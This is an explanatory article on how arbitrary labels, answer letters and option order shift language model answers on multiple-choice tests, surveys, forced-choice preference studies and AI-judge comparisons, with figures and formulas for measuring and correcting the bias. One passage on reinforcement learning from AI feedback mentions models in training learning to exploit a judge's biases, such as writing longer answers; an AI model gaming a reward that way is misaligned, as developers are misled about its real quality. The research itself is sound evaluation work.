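# When arbitrary identifiers and labels change what AI systems decide

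## What is an arbitrary label, and when should it make no difference?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes change a decision when nothing has changed except the label on an option. Suppose a model has to pick the longer of two rivers. Option A is the Danube, option B is the Ural, and the model answers A. Someone then puts the same question again with the rivers exchanged, so that A is the Ural and B the Danube. The model answers A again. The two replies look identical and contradict each other, because the model has now picked both rivers. (The Danube is longer, by some 400 kilometres.)

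A label is any name, letter, number, ID or list position that refers to an option, a person, an object or an agent (a program that acts on its own). A label is arbitrary when it carries no information relevant to the decision. The letters in the river question are arbitrary because its writer could have given either letter to either river.

### How a language model chooses

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, parts of rarer words, punctuation marks and single letters. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Each token has an arbitrary number that identifies it. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proves that renumbering the vocabulary and rearranging the model's weights to match leaves every probability unchanged. So the numbering gives "A" no advantage over "B".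 If a model tends to choose one over the other, that tendency comes from its trained weights.

When researchers can see a model's probabilities, they often compare those of the tokens A, B, C and D at the point where the answer should come, and take the most probable one as the answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, read answers this way from 19 open models. A chatbot instead writes out its answer, usually by sampling, which means drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, the chatbot will answer A in about six runs out of ten. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore give different answers even when no label has changed.

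A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. This should make repeated runs identical, but on commercial services it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to batching. A server processes many people's requests together, the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab got 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of one large open model at temperature 0, and 1,000 identical texts after it removed the dependence on batch size. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that the remaining variation at temperature 0 is mostly confined to items where two options score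 almost the same. Those are presumably also the items where a label can most easily change the model's choice.

A changed answer after a changed label may therefore be noise, which can be checked by repeating the identical prompt. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sort 90 research questions by how later papers had dealt with them, using categories such as "answered" and "not addressed". Mao measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Exact repeats at temperature 0 scored 0.95 and 0.91. When Mao replaced the category names with neutral codes and kept the definitions word for word, agreement with the original fell to 0.57. Rewording the prompt alone lowered it to 0.68, so the names cannot account for the whole drop, but run-to-run noise accounts for very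 little of it.

### Relabeling, invariance and equivariance

A relabeling is a consistent swap or renaming of labels that leaves everything else in the problem unchanged. Write x for the question as the model receives it, g for the relabeling, gx for the relabeled question, and f for the decision rule, meaning whatever turns a question into an answer. Two properties then have short definitions:

- Invariance: f(gx) = f(x). The decision about the underlying thing stays the same after relabeling.
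- Equivariance: f(gx) = g f(x). The answer, written in labels, changes exactly as the labels changed, so it still points to the same thing.

For example, a multiple-choice question might be which of three metals, labeled A, B and C, melts at the lowest temperature. The relabeling g changes A to B, B to C and C to A.

| Label | Original question, x | Relabeled question, gx |
|---|---|---|
| A | tin | zinc |
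| B | lead | tin |
| C | zinc | lead |

Tin is correct. A model that answers A to the original question should answer B to the relabeled one, because the relabeling g turns A into B. In symbols, f(x) = A and f(gx) = B = g f(x), which is equivariance. The same behaviour is invariance when the answers are written as metals, because both letters stand for tin.

Applying the invariance formula f(gx) = f(x) to the answer letters causes confusion. A model that answers A both before and after the choices are reordered satisfies the formula, even though its answer has changed from tin to zinc. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by putting the answer scores back in order of the choices' content before counting how many answers flipped.

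Neither property requires correct answers. A model that picks lead both times, answering B and then C, is equivariant but wrong. A steady score doesn't guarantee equivariance. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines permutation invariance for a whole test set, so that total performance should be about equal under any two orderings of the options. This is a weaker requirement than the one above, because a model could get 70 questions out of 100 right in one ordering and a different set of 70 right in another. As many as 60 answers could switch between right and wrong without changing the score.

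For a model that samples, the equation has to hold for probabilities instead of single answers. Suppose the model gives tin, lead and zinc probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the original question. Each metal should keep its probability after relabeling, so if A, B and C now stand for zinc, tin and lead, they should get 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) calls this equivariance in distribution. Individual runs may disagree, as long as each metal's long-run frequency stays the same.

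The idea also applies beyond answer lists. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) applies it to problems in which several agents act together. Two such problems are isomorphic, meaning the same except for their labels, if renaming the agents, states, actions and observations one for one turns one problem into the other, with every probability and reward unchanged. Any joint plan for one problem, renamed in the same way, then earns the same expected reward in the other.

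### Place, symbol and association

Position bias is a tendency to choose whatever is at a certain place in the prompt. Label bias is a tendency to choose a certain symbol or name, such as the letter A, wherever it appears. The two are hard to separate in an ordinary list of options, where A is also the first item. In *PageRecall* (2026), a benchmark for answering questions from scientific papers, the system under test answered 50 multiple-choice questions and chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. Because D was always the last option, we can't tell from these results whether the system favoured the letter D or the end of the list.

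Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. In one experiment they scrambled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and in another they removed the letters and had the model give the option's text. They measured how much a model's success at finding the correct answer varied with that answer's letter. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 57-subject test MMLU, scrambling barely changed the variation (from 5.5 to 5.1 percentage points), while removing the letters cut it to 1.0. Most of the bias in that model therefore came from the symbols. But *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which tested newer models on legal questions, found that position mattered more than the symbol.

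*Maya a1* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment, in which a decision model received several options with word-for-word identical descriptions and letters assigned to positions at random. The options differed only in position and letter, yet the model favoured certain positions and certain letters. A redesign that laid the options out in parallel removed the preference for positions but not the preference for letters.

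Names carry associations that bare letters mostly lack. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models a codebook for sorting news reports of American protests into eight categories, with names such as "rally" and "march" and a written definition for each. They then rearranged the definitions so that each appeared under another category's name. A model relying on the definitions would have used their new names. Mistral-7B, a small open model, did so for 10.75 percent of the reports and gave the familiar name for 55.8 percent. Most of the remaining answers matched neither. The gap is wide, although Mistral-7B is far from the strongest model available and a person using a codebook that called a march a rally would also make occasional mistakes.

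In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) distinguish this pull from a fixed lean towards the letter A. A model with a fixed lean favours the same option whatever the input, while a model that answers from associations matches the input against the option's name in preference to its written definition. Counting how often the model chooses each label can reveal the fixed lean but miss the associations.

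### When a label carries information

Some relabelings change the problem, and Musat, Pimentel and colleagues work out which ones in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026). If the task is to continue the pattern in a sequence such as "a b … a", the next symbol is b, because b followed a before. By the same rule, "u v … u" continues with v, and any consistent renaming leaves the task unchanged. But a task may also draw on remembered facts, such as that Paris belongs with France and Rome with Italy. Swapping Paris with Rome while leaving the countries alone then produces a different task with different answers, whereas swapping the countries as well keeps every pair intact. Musat and colleagues call a relabeling g admissible if it preserves such relations, meaning that a combination of tokens w belongs to the set of related tokens R exactly when g(w)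 does.

A string is arbitrary only relative to a task. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B are two versions of an open Chinese model. The number at the end of each name gives the model's parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, in billions. If both models vote on whether an essay should pass, and their votes count equally, swapping the names on the ballots should not change the result. But the names are useful to someone choosing a capable model. On a task that Azizi and colleagues built, the smaller version did no better than a coin toss, while the larger one was right 79 percent of the time.

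In the same study, option names hurt one small open model on one task and helped it on others. In the first task, the model had to escalate or hold a customer's support ticket according to a rule written only in the definition of one option. The names "escalate" and "hold" carried no information about the rule, and replacing them with A and B raised the model's accuracy from 74.2 to 89.3 percent. On ordinary classification tasks, where a name such as "positive" does describe its class, hiding the names lowered its accuracy from 84.9 to 80.7 percent.

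### Anonymity and neutrality

Voting theorists have long had terms for these requirements. Anonymity means that the voters' names do not matter, so the outcome stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Neutrality means that the candidates' names do not matter, so if two candidates trade places on every ballot, they also trade places in the outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines anonymity and neutrality with formulas for a choice between two alternatives. Each voter i casts a vote vᵢ, which is 1 for one alternative and −1 for the other, and the rule f turns the list of votes into 1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. Anonymity is an invariance, since it requires f to return the same result when the list is reordered. Neutrality is an equivariance, since it requires the result to reverse when every vote is reversed, or f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ). Under majority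 rule, the votes 1, 1, −1 give 1, the reordered votes −1, 1, 1 also give 1, and the reversed votes −1, −1, 1 give −1. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that satisfies both conditions, accepts every possible combination of votes, and responds positively to added support, so that one extra vote breaks a tie.

People sometimes give up these principles on purpose. A jury that needs a large majority to convict treats "guilty" and "not guilty" unequally, and the presumption of innocence is a good reason to do so. A shareholders' meeting that weights votes by holdings isn't anonymous. A fixed rule that follows both principles, and so ignores labels, also cannot name a single winner in some ties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* shows for three or more candidates.

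Nobody decided to favour A in the river question, and a measurement that depends on a label by accident partly measures the label's effect. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, knows 60 of the answers and replies D to the rest. If D is correct for a quarter of the remaining questions, the model scores 70. If D is correct for none of them, it scores 60 with the same knowledge. Similarly, if an employer's screening model favours whoever comes first in the file, the order of the file partly determines who is hired. An orchestrator, a model that assigns tasks to other models and combines their results, may pass work to "agent 1" because of the number. A single decision seldom reveals these effects, so researchers usually run the same case at least twice with the labels swapped, then test whether the difference exceeds chance.

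## How much do answer letters and option order change test results?

Multiple-choice tests make label effects easy to measure, because a researcher who knows the correct answer can move it to any letter and see whether the model still picks it. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 19 open models from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families. They used MMLU and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), which have four options per question, and CommonsenseQA, which has five.

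The models first answered the MMLU questions in their original form, then with every correct answer moved to A, then to B, to C and to D. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B-instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
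| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

The models saw one question at a time, without worked examples, so they could not notice that the answer was always A. Even so, Llama-30B gained 15 points when every correct answer was moved to A, and it overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had beaten it by 14 points on the original test. Llama-30B did best when the correct answer was A, GPT-3.5 Turbo when it was C, and Falcon-40B-instruct when it was D.

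### The spread of recall

Zheng and colleagues measured a model's bias toward particular answer letters by comparing its recall for each letter. Recall for the letter A is the share of questions with correct answer A that the model gets right. Their measure of bias, RStd, is the standard deviation of the recalls across letters. They used recall instead of counting how often the model picks each letter because a good model will pick C more often than A if C is correct more often.

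Here are two invented models taking a test of 400 questions, in which each letter is correct 100 times:

| Correct letter | Model 1: number right | Model 2: number right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Spread of recall | 0 | 10 |

Model 2's recalls all lie 10 points from their average of 60, so their standard deviation is 10. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 4.1 for Llama-2-70B, 8.5 for Llama-30B and 28.7, the highest, for Falcon-7B-instruct. Falcon-7B-instruct answered 25 percent of the questions correctly, which is no better than guessing.

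The measure assumes that questions whose correct answer is A are about as hard as questions whose correct answer is D. Zheng and colleagues checked this by shuffling the options at random, which did not consistently change the spread.

### Is it the letter or the place?

Scrambling the letters had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias, but removing them eliminated most of it, so Zheng and colleagues attributed the bias mainly to the letters. Across models, removing the letters lowered the spread by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC-Challenge and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA. But Llama-30B's spread on MMLU only fell from 8.5 to 7.0, and Llama-2-13B's rose from 7.5 to 9.6, so some models evidently also favoured certain positions in the list of options.

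Another problem with the comparison is that the researchers changed the prompt and the scoring method together. Without letters to compare, they had to compute the probability that an open model assigned to each option's full text, adjust it for length, and take the highest.

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) kept the letters in the prompt but scored the text of the options instead of the letters, which reduced the bias. So at least part of the drop that Zheng and colleagues saw may come from the scoring. Alzahrani and colleagues also repeated the scrambling experiment with 11 open models, but the change in bias varied so much between models that they called the test inconclusive. They then replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols that have no natural order, such as § and a Cyrillic letter, and shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. The bias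 changed unpredictably in both cases, and they could not tell how much of it came from the symbols and how much from the options' positions.

Simple remedies did not help much either. With plain letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo's spread on MMLU was 5.5. Zheng and colleagues reduced it to 3.8 by replacing the letters with the numbers 1 to 4, but putting the letters in brackets raised it to 8.1. Telling the model that the options were in random order and to consider them without bias raised it from 5.5 to 6.1.

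### Best orders, worst orders and leaderboards

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) report the largest figures in this literature, in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five sets of questions. For each question, they looked for an option order that would make the model answer correctly and one that would make it answer incorrectly. On abstract algebra, GPT-4 scored 57 percent with the original orders, 80 percent with the best ones and 27 percent with the worst. On a logic test, it scored 92 percent with the original orders, 97 percent with the best and 84 percent with the worst. InstructGPT's gaps between best and worst ranged from 43 to 74 percentage points.

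The researchers used the correct answers to choose the orders, so an ordinary test would not show swings like these. The gap is the share of questions that the model gets right in one order and wrong in another. Many of these questions have two plausible answers. One asks what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and offers both "overpriced" and "expensive". Gaps also tended to be larger on tests where the model made more errors. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices, and that its preference for certain positions then determines which one it picks.

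People use leaderboards, which rank models by test score, to decide which model to buy or build on. Alzahrani and colleagues ranked 11 models on MMLU, then moved every correct answer to the same letter and ranked them again. Of the 55 possible pairs of models, 15 changed order when the correct answers were all at A, 13 when they were all at B or all at C, and 4 when they were all at D. With every answer at A, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 41.8 to 66.4 percent, which moved it from last place to first.

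A real test would not put every answer at A, so the researchers also tried an ordinary shuffle of the options. They used three MMLU subjects whose questions they had checked by hand, because an option such as "all of the above" stops making sense when it moves. Five of the 11 models changed rank, and one, Yi-6B, fell from third to ninth. But the models scored only 24 to 45 percent on these subjects after the shuffle, and guessing gives 25 percent. With so much guessing, the rankings would be fragile even without a shuffle.

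Replacing A, B, C and D with other symbols throughout the test also changed the models' ranking and lowered their accuracy. By contrast, small changes to the instructions, such as leaving out the name of the subject, barely affected the ranking. The researchers found the rankings least stable among small and medium-sized models. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters.

### Current models on questions with a correct answer

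The effect has become much smaller in the strongest models, especially when they reason before they answer. In 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the answer-moving test on MMLU with newer models. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between a model's scores for its best and worst letters. The first three rows use Zheng and colleagues' figures for comparison. For the last column, the prompt included "Let's think step by step".

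| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 27.0 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3 | |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.1 | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Newer and larger models are not always steadier. DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, yet its gap for direct answers is slightly wider than Llama-2-70B's, a much smaller model from 2023. The two studies used different prompts and different methods for reading the answers, so a difference of one point means little. DeepSeek-V4's gap fell to 1.5 points when it wrote out its reasoning.

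Adding examples to the prompt could widen the gap. Qwen3-1.7B's gap grew to 56.9 points when Li and colleagues added five examples with direct answers. They suspect the correct answers in such examples may be unevenly spread across the letters. Even GPT-5.2 had a gap of 8.1 points when the examples included step-by-step reasoning.

Larger effects also remain outside English. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese and 6.0 in both Arabic and Japanese. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's stayed below 3.5 in every language. Li and colleagues describe thinking models, which are trained to produce long reasoning before they answer, as nearly immune to position bias. Their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had almost no bias to remove.

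*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) covers models from more developers. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 five-option questions from the American law school admission test, then shuffled the options once. After the shuffle, GPT-5 got three questions wrong that it had previously got right, and two right that it had got wrong. The corresponding numbers were five and six for Claude Opus 4, and four and three for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

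When the options were shuffled, two small models in the same study, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, switched between right and wrong on 25 to 30 percent of the questions. The switches almost cancelled out, with 150 in one direction and 158 in the other for the smaller model. Ku also asked the models every question five times without changing anything. The small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35 and 45 percent of the questions, so they would probably have changed many of their answers without the shuffle.

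The strong models' steadiness is also weaker evidence against bias than it seems. GPT-5 got almost 99 percent of these questions right, and a letter is less likely to change a model's answer on a question it can answer reliably. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models, describes an experiment in which Tamba tested four commercial models on every possible answer order. Tamba could detect position bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent. Google's Gemma 4 31B changed at most 2.4 percent of its answers when *Maya a1* rotated the options through every position, but this result calls for the same caution because the model's accuracy on those three small sets of questions was at least 96 percent.

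Models still favor some answer options over others on harder material. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had models choose between candidate answers to questions about videos. Phi-3.5, a weak model, chose A too often and F, the last option, too rarely, with a steady decline in between. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse, did not choose the first option too often, but they still chose the last one too rarely.

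The overall result can also stay stable while many individual answers change. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used a social bias test that lets a model decline to judge by choosing "unknown". The researchers ran every question with that option in first, second and third place. Using a single fixed arrangement would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, which is small enough to ignore when comparing models. Yet the model switched between judging and declining on 7.8 percent of the questions when the options moved, so anyone relying on a particular answer would have to take option order into account.

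### Questionnaires with no correct answer

Researchers also give models opinion polls and other questionnaires, and treat the results as evidence of a model's views or of which people it best represents. These questions have no correct answer, so it is harder to tell whether a model prefers an option or just its letter.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey. For each question, they recorded how each model divided its probability among the answer letters. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

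To describe how evenly the answers were spread, they used normalized entropy. If option i has probability pᵢ and there are k options, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k.

H is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. With two options, a 90–10 split gives 0.47.

The entropy of human answers varies greatly between questions. Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, but most say no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Each model's answers had about the same entropy for both questions, which suggested that something other than the content was driving them.

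Much of the effect was a preference for the letter A. The researchers put the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, and averaged the probability each model gave to A. With k options, an unbiased model would average 1/k. All the models deviated substantially from this, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer favoured A especially strongly. People filling in surveys also tend to favour early options, but many models favoured the letter A even when it was no longer first.

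Averaging a model's answers over the option orders removes this bias. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 whatever A stands for. It then seems to represent a population that is 80 percent male when "male" is option A, and 80 percent female when "female" is. The average is 50 percent for each. A real preference would remain after averaging. If the model gave "male" a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other, the average would be 0.8.

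Base models, which have only learned to predict text, split their answers almost evenly among the options on every question, whatever their size, with entropy close to 1. Models further trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

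An even split is perhaps a sensible response when someone asks a language model about its sex or health insurance, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar problem in opinion surveys with several thousand questions. A model appeared to agree most with whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. This offers a simpler explanation for some results in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), where Santurkar and colleagues found that base models matched the opinions of people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Those groups' answers are the closest to an even split within their categories of income, ideology and religion.

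Newer and larger models also change their survey answers when the format changes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". In a separate test, they had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option. All five models changed some of their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. A researcher comparing a model with, say, Japan and Brazil could therefore get a different result by reversing the scale.

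Balancing the labels is necessary, but it does not by itself make a questionnaire reliable. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) tested whether the order of two yes-or-no questions affects a model as it affects people, and found that several verdicts depended on which label stood for which answer. Kang recommends balancing the labels and also checking that a model doesn't put nearly all its probability on one answer. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) gave models the World Values Survey and got significantly different results depending on whether the models reasoned first and whether their answers were sampled.

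### Do larger models or forced choices reveal stable preferences?

Defenders of this kind of research can reply that weak models and vague rating scales cause the problem, and that a large model choosing between two concrete outcomes will show consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues took that approach in 2025, with choices such as saving a number of lives in one country or another. They concluded that models develop value systems of their own, and that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others.

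*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) presented models with international crises and randomized the order of five possible responses. If position had no effect, each place would receive 20 percent of the choices. Over 29,580 answers about escalation, Claude chose the first place 22.1 percent of the time and the second 18.8 percent, with the others in between. This difference is small but too consistent to be chance. The result rules out a large position bias, but it doesn't show that Claude has stable preferences about nuclear war, because a model that picked at random would also spread its answers evenly over the five places.

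Small models do much worse, and reasoning doesn't reliably help. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters economic choices that have no right answer, and estimated a position bias term that is zero when position has no effect. After the models explained their reasoning, the term grew from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the preferred position reversed. Part of the growth may have occurred because reasoning generally made the models' choices more deterministic. On MMLU, by contrast, the same kind of prompt usually reduced the bias. This is probably because reasoning can lead a model to a fact when there is one to find, but in a choice of taste it may only justify the option the model already leaned towards.

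Forced choices have a clear advantage over rating scales because the researcher can offer each pair in both orders. A model that always takes the first option will then choose each outcome half the time and appear indifferent. When Khan and colleagues re-examined the finding about the value of lives, they presented 11 countries in pairs, in both orders, and had GPT-4o rate its preference on a four-point scale with no midpoint. It favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. Khan and colleagues then added a fifth point in the middle, "No preference", and GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

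Khan and colleagues take this to mean that the format produced the ranking of countries, but the two results are compatible. A donor who considers two charities equally good may still tend to pick the same one when "both" is not allowed. Alternatively, training may have taught GPT-4o to give neutral answers on sensitive subjects, in which case the forced choice reveals a preference that the neutral option conceals. Swapping the order of the countries can't distinguish these explanations, because both results came from comparisons already run in both orders. A better test would be whether GPT-4o favours the same countries when it isn't asked for its opinion, for example when it divides a relief budget.

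## Do AI judges favour an answer because of its place or its label?

Many tasks, such as summarising a news article, have no answer key. Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often ask another language model to judge which of two models' summaries is better. A typical prompt contains the article, one summary headed "Assistant A", another headed "Assistant B", and an instruction to reply A or B for the better summary, or C for a tie. The letters and places are arbitrary, so a judge that answers A should answer B when the summaries are swapped.

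Developers use these verdicts to rank models, by adding up wins and losses over many questions, and to train them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge ranks a model's candidate answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, name position bias as a known weakness of this method. A model in training usually can't control where its answers appear, so it can't learn to exploit a judge's bias towards the second position, as it could learn to write longer answers for a judge biased towards length. But a judge with position bias will still reward many worse answers.

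Soon after researchers began using models as judges, they noticed that the order of the answers could change the verdict. In *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Peiyi Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT to compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. By choosing the order, they could make Vicuna win on 66 of 80 questions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (not the Zheng group that studied multiple-choice questions) gave GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers. It reached the same verdict in both orders for 65 percent of the pairs.

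### How often does order decide?

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested three low-cost models on 1,000 pairs of news summaries from the SummEval dataset. Each model judged every pair in both orders at temperature 0 and replied with a single letter. The table counts the pairs on which a model's verdict changed with the order. "Other changes" covers cases such as a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

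| Judge | First place won both times | Second place won both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |

When the two summaries swapped places, a judge sometimes chose the same place again, and so picked each summary once. In those cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second place 99.87 percent of the time, GPT-4o-mini 91 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 64 percent. If the counts cover the whole sample, place decided the winner in about 80 percent of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5, 30 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 11 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

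If a developer had shown each pair to Claude Haiku 4.5 only once, always with the new system's summary second, the new system would have won at least 794 of the 1,000 comparisons. It would have lost at least 794 if its summaries had always come first.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the effect is small. The model probably slightly favours the answer in second place, because 106 tosses of a fair coin would split as unevenly as 68 to 38 only about once in 200 tries. But when Zhang and colleagues estimated the strength of this preference, the range of plausible values included zero.

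The experiment can't separate the effect of place from that of the letter, because "Assistant A" always came first. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also sensitive to order outside news summaries. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 judges on questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the five that most often gave contradictory verdicts when the answers swapped places.

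### Contradicting oneself without taking sides

A judge can be inconsistent without favouring either place. If a judge saw each pair in both orders and chose at random each time, it would contradict itself on about half of the pairs, and those contradictions would divide about evenly between first and second place. A judge that always chose second place would contradict itself on every pair.

We can therefore tell little about the cause from an inconsistency rate alone. In *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025), Mistral-7B compared student essays and was inconsistent in 51.4 percent of cases when the order was reversed. The model wasn't just guessing, although random choices would produce about the same rate. Shibata and Miyamura counted contradictory verdicts as ties and turned the remaining preferences into grades. On one of their two essay collections, agreement with human markers, measured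 by a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, was 0.62 for these grades but only 0.43 when the same model graded each essay directly. A judge that is reliable on clear cases could produce this pattern whether it follows order or guesses on close ones.

Random contradictions tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference for one place skews the result if one system appears there more often than its rivals. Collecting more verdicts in the same arrangement only makes the skewed result look more certain.

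### Display order as a term in a formula

Statisticians have long used paired-comparison models to turn wins and losses into scores, for example to rate chess players. Cai and colleagues use a version that includes display order. If p is the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = sᵢ − sⱼ + a·b.

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. On the right, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores the judge implicitly gives the two answers, though in practice Cai and colleagues fit one score for each competing system. The number a is 1 if answer i comes first and −1 if it comes second. The judge's order effect, b, is positive if the judge favours first place and negative if it favours second.

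Suppose a judge prefers answer X to answer Y 88 percent of the time when X comes first and 50 percent of the time when X comes second. The logarithms of the odds are about 2 and 0, which gives two equations:

- X first: gap in scores + b = 2
- X second: gap in scores − b = 0

Adding them gives a gap of 1, and subtracting them gives b = 1. Without the order effect, the logarithm of the odds would be 1, so the judge would prefer X about 73 percent of the time. Averaging 88 and 50 gives 69 percent, which slightly understates the preference. Cai and colleagues fit the order term because averaged percentages generally don't match any single set of scores.

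In this model, order matters most when the answers are about equally good. In the next table, b stays at 1 and only the gap in scores changes.

| Gap in scores | X wins when first | X wins when second | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 38 |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 22 |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 4 |

A test that compares a weak model with a strong one may therefore show almost no position bias, even if the same judge would be unreliable for choosing between two leading models. Developers also need a judge most for close comparisons.

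Zhang and colleagues fitted a similar model with an extra term for ties. For two equally good summaries, their estimates imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second over the first at odds of about 110 to 1. The odds are about 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 5 to 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The order effect can sometimes be worked out even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose X comes first against Y, Y first against Z, and Z first against X. Adding the three equations cancels the scores:

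(x − y + b) + (y − z + b) + (z − x + b) = 3b.

If an AI judge always sees a new system's answer first when comparing it with older systems, and never compares the older systems with each other, no amount of data can separate the new system's quality from the judge's preference for the first answer. A high score for the new system and a strong preference for the first answer would produce the same verdicts.

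Cai and colleagues collected about 410,000 verdicts from their 21 judges, on three sets of questions and with the answers shown in both orders. The estimated order effects differed in both size and direction, so no single correction would work for every judge. For the five most order-sensitive judges, the researchers then discarded 95 percent of the verdicts from one of the two orders. A ranking that ignored both order and the judges' identities became markedly worse at predicting people's preferences, while rankings that included a term for order stayed stable.

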